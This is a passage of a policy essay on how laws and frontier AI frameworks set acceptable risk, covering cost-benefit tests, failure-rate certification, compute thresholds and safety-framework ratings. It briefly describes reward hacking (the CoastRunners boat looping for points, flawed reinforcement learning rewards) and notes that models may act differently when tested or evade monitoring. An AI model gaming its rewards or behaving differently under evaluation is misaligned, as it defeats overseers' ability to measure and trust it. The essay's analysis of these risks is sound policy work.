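where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and B is the expected benefit. The highest probability that passes is therefore B ÷ L.

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $200 billion and might cause a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefit if the probability of that loss is 2%. An assessor who puts the probability at 0.1% calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and approves the model. One who puts it at 10% calculates an expected loss of $1 trillion and rejects it. Informed people disagree about the dangers of AI by at least this much, so approval could depend on which assessor the developer hires.

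The line also moves with the size of the loss.

| Possible loss | Highest probability that passes with benefits of $200 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 2% |
| Everyone's death, at $13 million per life | About 2 in a million |

The first row means that a model certain to cause a billion-dollar catastrophe would pass. The last row multiplies eight billion people by roughly the value that American transport officials put on preventing one death. They chose that value for decisions such as whether to install crash barriers, and nobody knows whether it makes sense for extinction. But an assessor who takes extinction seriously would have to use some figure of this kind, and the choice can change the permitted risk by a factor of 10,000.

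The test sets no upper limit on risk. If the expected benefits were $5 trillion, a model with a 49% chance of causing the $10 trillion loss would pass. A developer could also raise the permitted risk by forecasting more benefits, for example by claiming that next year's model will cure several diseases, which would be hard to refute. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to price.

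A model can pass under the bill's definition even if its developer ignores a cheap precaution. Suppose the $10 trillion loss has a probability of 1%, so the expected loss is $100 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would halve it. The precaution would be worth $50 billion, fifty times its cost. Hand's formula and the British rule would both require it, but the bill's definition would not, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk without it.

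Still, weighing risks against benefits has an advantage over a fixed ceiling, which sets the same limit for a model that designs vaccines as for one that writes advertisements, even though people might reasonably accept more risk from the first. American drug regulators, for example, approve cancer drugs with side effects they would not allow in a cough syrup.

A cancer patient, however, receives both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse both. Much of the gain from an AI model goes to its developer and its customers, while a pandemic would also kill people who had never used the model, many of them in other countries. The bill's definition adds up the benefits regardless of who receives them. The American nuclear goals, by contrast, give a plant's neighbours the same protection however much electricity it produces.

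### Adding up the risks

The test applies to one model at a time. Suppose ten developers each release a model with benefits of $200 billion and a 1.9% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. Every model passes. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.981¹⁰ ≈ 17.5%.

The benefits also add up, to $2 trillion, if the ten models do different things. But if they are ten rival chatbots, most customers of the tenth could have used one of the other nine, so counting its benefits in full overstates what society gains by allowing it. The definition doesn't specify whether an assessor should count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds.

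A legislature could avoid this by setting a total risk for the whole industry and dividing it among developers, as aviation regulators divided their one in ten million among 100 failures. It would need a rule for dividing the total, because otherwise the first few developers could use it up and leave nothing for a later, safer one. Aviation regulators had an easier task, because all 100 failures belong to one aircraft and one manufacturer.

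Adding up risks is difficult even within one company. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers usually judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how they combine the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation into one decision. It isn't settled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a model, or whether a developer may make up for it by reducing another.

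### Proving a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate, δ (delta), and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then prove statistically that its system fails no more often than that. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot derive δ and that developers should not choose it, because it expresses how much failure society will accept.

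Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The tester takes many pictures of pedestrians and alters each one slightly, adding glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For every altered picture, the tester records how close the software came to a wrong answer, and estimates from the pattern how often it would be wrong. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. The authority could also divide δ among glare, scratches and noise according to how often drivers encounter each.

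A simpler calculation shows how much evidence such a proof needs. If a system fails with probability δ in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − δ)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below δ, a tester needs enough successful trials to push that chance down to 5%, which takes about

n = 3 ÷ δ

trials without a single failure. A limit of 1% requires about 300 trials, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one in a billion per hour for their car, which would take 3 billion hours. A million cars driving for an hour a day would need just over eight years.

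Levy and Perl's own method might need far more data or a strong assumption. Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to bound the error, would by itself require about 2.3 billion billion samples to establish a risk of one in a billion with 99% confidence. Fitting a bell curve to the near misses reduces that number, but only if the curve still holds for events much rarer than any the tester has seen. In one comparison, the method estimated that a system was right 94.44% of the time when the true figure was 94.61%. That is excellent for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The braking case is an illustration, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real system to future work.

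The approach suits tasks that a system repeats under similar conditions and can fail in testing without hurting anyone. A regulator could use it today for automatic braking or a program that reads X-rays. It is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, mainly because the trials would have to include catastrophes. Nobody can release a model 300 times to test whether it causes one, and 300 uneventful releases of earlier models would prove little about a more capable model.

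Attackers also break the assumption of independence. If a model refuses all of 3 million randomly chosen requests for help with a weapon, its developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one such request in a million succeeds. But attackers search for a request that works, and once they find one they can reuse it and publish it. Levy and Perl therefore exclude malicious attacks, as well as conditions outside the certified range.

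Even for ordinary failures, certification depends on someone describing the right failure. Levy and Perl note that no commercial air crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main standard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its specification required. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a faulty sensor made the software push the nose down. It therefore classed that failure as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply.

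### What developers use instead

AI developers mostly avoid probabilities and use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, for several months, it lets OpenAI achieve a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Some companies stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that require increasingly strict security and safeguards.

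A threshold is easier to test than a probability, because a developer can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But risk depends not only on the model's ability but also on who wants to misuse it and what equipment they can buy. If the price of laboratory equipment fell by half, the risk would rise even if the model stayed the same. Ziosi and colleagues warn that thresholds often neglect such outside factors, which makes it hard to justify a given level of safeguards.

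Many developers also look at marginal risk, which is how much a model increases the danger over some baseline. The baseline may be what a person can do unaided, the world before such models existed, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice matters because a chatbot that gives useful advice on making a poison may add a lot to what people could do in 2020 but nothing to what they can already learn from a rival's chatbot.

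If regulators compare each new model only with the one before it, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the first model in a series creates a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, and the rule lets each later model raise the risk by up to 10% over its predecessor. If every model uses the full allowance, the annual risk reaches about 1% after 24 more releases, without any of them breaking the rule. European railway regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they prevent this drift by requiring each new system to be at least as safe overall.

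The reasoning behind marginal risk has some merit, because withholding a dangerous model may protect nobody if a rival has already released a similar one. The policy Anthropic used in 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards in such a case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small, and OpenAI's had a similar clause. But if a competitor reasons the same way, both weaken their safeguards and the total risk rises.

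A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must define criteria for when each systemic risk is acceptable, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, and explain how it will use them. It must include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements in what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it or withhold the model.

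However, the code lets each developer choose its acceptable level of risk. Two companies could choose very different tiers and both comply, if each justified its choice to the EU's AI Office. The code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", as well as in percentages or euros. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable rate and every manufacturer has to meet it.

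### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers, has compared companies' promises with normal practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025) rates twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

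| Developer | Overall score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. But such a company would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, because no company does this well.

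No framework gave a probability of severe harm that the company would accept, though several described the harm. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither framework specified whether the company would release a model with a 1% chance of causing such harm. No company described a process for choosing its level of tolerance, and almost none sought outside advice on it.

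The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company would do well if it made detailed promises and ignored them, and badly if it was careful but published little. Raters can also disagree: AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its 34% is for an earlier version.

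These reservations make the ranking doubtful, but they hardly affect the finding about probabilities, because anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability.

### The charge of false precision

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving out the number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single figure can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, especially when officials use it to compare very different risks. Because there is no record of AI catastrophes to draw on, a company that published an estimate of 0.03% would be guessing, and readers might mistake the figure's precision for knowledge. The Reactor Safety Study drew on much better data, and its margins of error were still badly wrong.

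This is a good objection to precise estimates of risk, but a weaker objection to stating how much risk is acceptable. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a decision, like a speed limit, so it can be too strict or too lax but not falsely precise. The NRC has treated its goals this way for forty years, using them to guide its judgement and warning its staff against relying on the calculations alone.

A written limit on risk can be useful even if nobody can measure against it. Companies already choose a level of risk whenever they release a model, and writing it down lets other people object to it and notice if the company later retreats from it. Outsiders could notice xAI's retreat only because a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, released in August 2025, dropped them, and Stelling and colleagues report that the company's Grok 4 model had by then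 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

If legislators write a probability into law, they will also have to specify how to handle conflicting estimates. The two assessors of the $10 trillion loss gave estimates of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, so the model fails the test. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities of very different sizes, is 1%, so the model passes. A rule requiring every credible estimate to fall below the line would reject the model, and a rule requiring only one to do so would approve it. The NRC chose the ordinary average for its safety goals and told its staff to examine the uncertainty as well. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't specify a rule, although with estimates this far apart, the choice of rule would matter more than whether the line is at 2% or 4%.

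## Proxies that stand in for the outcome

California's SB 53 can apply to a model before anybody has estimated how dangerous it is. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number that developers can work out from their own records. Legislators chose the number of operations as a proxy for danger, much as waterworks test for coliform bacteria because their presence can indicate more harmful bacteria.

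A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the outcome it stands in for. It can stop doing so when technology changes, or when firms learn to improve their score on the proxy without improving the outcome.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can argue about a bicycle, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart used the example to show how a word with a settled core of meaning also has debatable cases around it.

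*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the same rule to argue that "vehicle" may be a poor proxy for what the park authority wanted, even if everyone agrees on what a vehicle is. In the philosopher Frederick Schauer's terms, which the article borrows, a rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that its purpose gives reason to cover. A vehicle ban meant to reduce diesel fumes is over-inclusive because it also keeps out electric cars, while one meant to keep the park quiet is under-inclusive because it still allows large loudspeakers.

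Schauer didn't conclude that such rules are bad. A speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

### Misspecified goals in AI training and in law

People who train AI systems have the same problem. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win but rewarded it for scoring points, which were easier to use as a goal. The program learned to score more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over. Its boat crashed into others, occasionally caught fire, and never finished the race.

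AI safety researchers distinguish what designers want a system to do (the ideal specification), what they build into it (the design specification) and what it does (the revealed specification). They call a system misspecified when its behaviour departs from the ideal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* applies these terms to law. A rule's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, its text to the design specification, and its effects once officials have enforced it and courts have interpreted it to the revealed specification.

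A court can interpret a badly drafted statute sensibly, whereas a computer applies a scoring formula exactly as written. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", which on a literal reading includes breaking a website's terms of service. Prosecutors charged several people on that basis before courts settled on narrower definitions. However, a company can pay lawyers and engineers to look for loopholes, while the program steering the boat found its circles by trial and error.

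### Orbits, tape recorders and diesel engines

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, a missile that put a warhead on an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it completed an orbit. An object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the missile complied with the treaty. It could also evade the American early-warning system. The Americans eventually expanded that system to detect the missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly named fractional orbital missiles.

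The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed more completely. Record companies and equipment makers had argued for years about whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Congress allowed the copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. It expected digital audio tape to become standard in American homes and wrote the Act's definitions to fit that format. The Act applied to devices that could copy a "digital musical recording", a term it defined to exclude recordings on any object that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive.

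Digital tape never caught on, and people began to keep their music on computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the Act did not cover it, because the Rio took its music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer, but they would not override the plain words of the definition, even though a Senate report had set out the law's purpose.

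Diesel emissions testing failed in another way, because the regulator measured the right thing but did so in a laboratory rather than on the road. The EPA limited the nitrogen oxides that an engine could emit and checked the limit by running engines through a set driving cycle. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to run cleanly in that kind of driving, but to save fuel and pollute more on long stretches of highway. Seven manufacturers settled with the federal government in 1998 over about 1.3 million engines, which could emit up to three times the legal amount. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, recounts this history and the Volkswagen scandal that followed. Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road,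 some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

American rules specifically forbade the kind of software Volkswagen used, but the ban did little good until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Regulators had enforced the official test for years without noticing anything wrong.

### Ten to the twenty-sixth power

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use training computation as a threshold. It required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use the 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

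Engineers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a language model as

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion adjustable values and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take it over. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what a leading chip could do in 2023, it would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, and 32,000 such chips would need about three months.

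Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several reasons for using training compute as a proxy in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Every model needs computation to train, and models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test, and others can verify it afterwards. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was aimed at future models.

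The United States had already used operation counts in its export controls on powerful computers. In 1991 it defined a "supercomputer" as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers abroad soon became much faster, and officials raised the limit six times, to 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines could not keep that computing power from anyone. The government still kept this type of control until 2006.

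### Frontier models below the threshold

Training computation may be going the same way. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

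These figures do not exempt Anthropic from the American laws. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models may well have crossed it. But some duties apply model by model. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a large developer's safety framework must cover each of its frontier models, so the framework could leave out a model below the threshold even if that model was among the most capable in the world. A competitor that had never trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would not be a frontier developer.

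backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. Many proposals assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model, and this becomes harder as the necessary cluster shrinks. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of Anthropic's strongest models, even with the more efficient methods of 2026. Either way, computation is a less stable proxy than the plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for, because a bomb's need for plutonium does not fall whenever somebody publishes a better algorithm.

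### A threshold that officials can only raise

Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take a third as many in 2024 and a twenty-seventh as many in 2026, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year.

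The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computation threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would review the threshold at least every two years to decide whether an increase was warranted. The same clause would require the official to choose the level that best covers models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. If those advances made smaller models dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them. Congress may drop this restriction, since the bill is still being rewritten.

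There is a case for letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more and more harmless models will cross a fixed threshold and create paperwork for their developers. Congress may also not want an agency to extend its own power to companies that legislators meant to leave alone. Congress can lower the threshold by passing another law, but that is slow, and Kaplan's figures suggest that lowering it is the more urgent correction. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. California chose a middle course, requiring a state department to recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027.

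### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Researchers often express loss as perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered Pachocki's proposal much better than counting computation alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

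Kaplan welcomed the proposal but showed how far loss and ability can diverge. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
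| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was much more capable. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, and which can greatly improve the model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to raise its score without doing the intended task. This kind of training sent the boat round in circles.

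### Spending and revenue

Some bills use cost as a proxy, which accountants can check. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computation. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the computation a given sum buys has historically doubled about every two years. At that rate, $100 million would buy four times as many operations in four years, so a fixed dollar threshold would exempt larger and larger models unless someone lowered it.

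Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though it shows which companies can afford to comply and, roughly, how widely people use their products. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so a start-up that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters uses a company's value instead, and would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan does not define "AI company".

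The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new system would have no revenue from the previous year, so it might be exempt when people knew least about it. Lieu and a colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because it began during a structured test with an unreleased model, and the bill deals with incidents outside such tests and with systems that companies offer to others.

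### Safety tests

A test of what a model can do is a more direct measure of danger than the amount spent on computation, but it's still a proxy. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compares volunteers with and without a model in a simulated biological attack. But the volunteers don't have to avoid the police, and a determined attacker may keep trying for much longer.

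Capability tests are most reassuring when a model fails them. If a model can't complete a fairly easy version of a dangerous task, it probably can't complete the real one, so developers use such failures to put an upper limit on the risk. Once models pass, the test no longer provides that limit, and somebody has to devise a harder test. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warns that developers are running short of tests hard enough for this purpose. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had cautioned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected of them. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

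### Filters and repairs

The best defence of a crude proxy is that regulators need it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using computation as such a filter, because it cannot measure every risk or show precisely how harmful a model might be. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation of each costs $1 million. Evaluating them all would cost $1 billion. If a filter picks out 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, evaluating only those would cost $40 million.

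Evaluators will discover that 31 of the 40 models are harmless and let them go, but nobody will examine the tenth dangerous model, so nobody will learn that the filter missed it. A regulator should therefore set the threshold low and keep the first duty light, perhaps a short report on how the developer trained and tested the model. A low threshold would be much harder to justify if crossing it meant applying for a licence.

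One repair is a purpose clause, a passage in the law that explains what the rule is for and can instruct courts to interpret it accordingly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* argues that even judges who prefer the literal text must obey such an instruction. A purpose clause could help a court decide whether a drone is a vehicle. It would help much less with a number, because no judge could fairly read 10²⁶ as 10²⁵ and fine a developer for exceeding a threshold that was not in the law. There is also little evidence on how well purpose clauses work.

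Scheduled review handles numerical proxies better, if officials take it seriously and act quickly. Many agencies treat such reviews as a formality. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. In October 2023 the department issued a rule restricting those chips too, and brought it into force in less than a week. Nvidia still had most of a year to sell them.

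AI may change too fast for the FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow roughly a hundredfold between reviews. Any new threshold would then take effect at least 180 days after publication.

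Lawmakers can also use several triggers at once, but the result depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's failed HB 286, which reserved its heaviest duties for developers that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and earned at least $500 million a year. Joining the tests with "and" protects small companies, but it also exempts any developer that falls short on either test from those duties. A law covers a capable model trained with little computation only if it uses "or", so that a high score on a test of ability is enough by itself. Kaplan favours combining measures, including capability benchmarks taken after all training is finished and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

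The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. This makes the threshold harder to game. It also makes the rules somewhat less predictable, since a developer can count its operations in advance but can't be sure what the Commission will decide.

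## Requiring a process and an outside judge instead of an outcome

Regulators can use a computation threshold to decide which developers to watch, but the law still has to require something of those developers. Most frontier AI laws require a process in which the developer analyses its own risks, publishes a plan for controlling them, follows the plan and reports serious incidents. Some newer laws and bills add an outside judge who checks the developer's work. Legislators can enact either requirement without describing a safe outcome, which is a large part of the appeal.

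### When to regulate planning

This approach, management-based regulation, is much older than AI law. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) conclude in *Management-Based Regulation* that it can work well when firms differ so much that no single design suits them all and their results are relatively hard for a regulator to monitor. If the firms were alike, the regulator could prescribe whatever worked best, and if their results were easy to measure, it could set a limit and let the firms decide how to meet it.

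American meat plants meet both conditions. Government inspectors had long examined carcasses by "poke and sniff", but nobody can see or smell *Salmonella*. A plant that grinds beef also needs different precautions from one that cures ham. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A factory that makes cooked hamburgers might apply it like this:

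1. List the hazards at every stage, such as bacteria in the raw beef.
2. Find the points where the factory can control them, such as the oven.
3. Set a limit at each point, such as a minimum temperature of 71°C in the middle of the burger.
4. Decide how often to check the temperature, and keep records.
5. Decide what to do when a batch misses the limit, including how to find the cause and keep the batch off the market.

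The factory does not need approval for its plan, but inspectors may read the plan and records and take their own samples. The factory breaks the rule if its plan falls short of the department's requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

AI developers clearly meet the condition about results, since nobody can directly measure how much catastrophic risk a model creates. It is less clear that they meet the condition about differences, because only a few companies train frontier models and their methods are broadly similar. A regulator could therefore, in principle, write one rulebook for all of them, but the methods change so quickly that a rulebook written in January might be out of date by December.

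Planning rules also rely on firms knowing their own risks well. A hamburger factory can look up the temperature that kills bacteria, but AI developers have no equivalent reference for the test score at which a model becomes able to help someone start a pandemic. The developer knows more than the inspector, but may still not know enough to set the right limit.

### *Salmonella* and toxic chemicals

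Before the 1996 rule, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* on about 20% of the chickens it tested. In the first years after plants adopted HACCP, the figure was around 10%. By 2005 it had risen to about 16%, and it fell again after the department concentrated its testing on the plants with the worst results.

The first fall can't be attributed to planning alone, because the same rule also set performance standards limiting *Salmonella*. Those limits were hard to enforce. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department could not enforce its ground beef limit against a Texas plant, partly because the bacteria might already have been in the meat when the plant bought it.

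The economist Lori Bennear studied planning without such limits in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen American states had required manufacturers that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and plan how to use or release less of them. Most did not require a plant to carry out its plan. Bennear compared how releases changed during the 1990s in states with and without a planning law, using figures that about 31,000 plants reported to the federal government.

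The planning laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, a large effect for laws that mostly required paperwork, but the effect faded about six years after a state adopted its law. This is possibly because plants found cheap improvements, such as fixing a leak or changing a solvent, when they wrote their first plans and had fewer left to find later. The estimate is uncertain because the plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution.

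The states got this result without a target, but Bennear could discover it only because somebody was counting pounds of chemicals. That count, like the Department of Agriculture's count of contaminated chickens, let people notice when the benefits shrank. If planning by AI developers reduced the risk of a catastrophe by 30% and the effect faded after six years, probably nobody would know.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

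California's SB 53 applies the planning approach to frontier AI. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

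CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the law a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required outside audits. New York's RAISE Act requires a similar framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, will require independent audits from 2028.

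Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. They normally have to let outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and can restrict or withdraw a model, so public officials can reject a developer's plan.

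No official in California has to approve a framework. A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. The state can fine a developer that promises three outside teams will test every model and then uses two, but it would struggle to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because critics can compare them and complain about the vague ones. But the best framework in SaferAI's ratings scored only 34%, and a company could follow a much worse one exactly.

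### Following a plan and having a good one

An outside judge could check whether a developer follows its plan, or whether the plan is good enough. Suppose the plan requires the developer to ask its model 50 questions about biological weapons before each release. An auditor with access to the records can check that all 50 were asked. Judging whether the plan is adequate requires an assessor to decide whether those are the right questions, whether 50 are enough, and what should happen if the model answers 12 of them.

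The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has separate procedures for checking compliance and adequacy. A large frontier developer would hire an outside auditor every year to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the company's conduct were adequate.

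Compliance audits are easier to start with because they don't require a theory of safety. They can catch a company that skips a test to meet a launch date. But the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software would have passed an audit against its specification.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private bodies to regulate AI dates to at least 2019, when the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark first published a version of it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they argue that governments face two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators and officials can't turn laws into technical requirements fast enough. The second, which they call the democratic deficit, is that if governments leave the details to industry, private engineers decide how much danger to accept in exchange for innovation.

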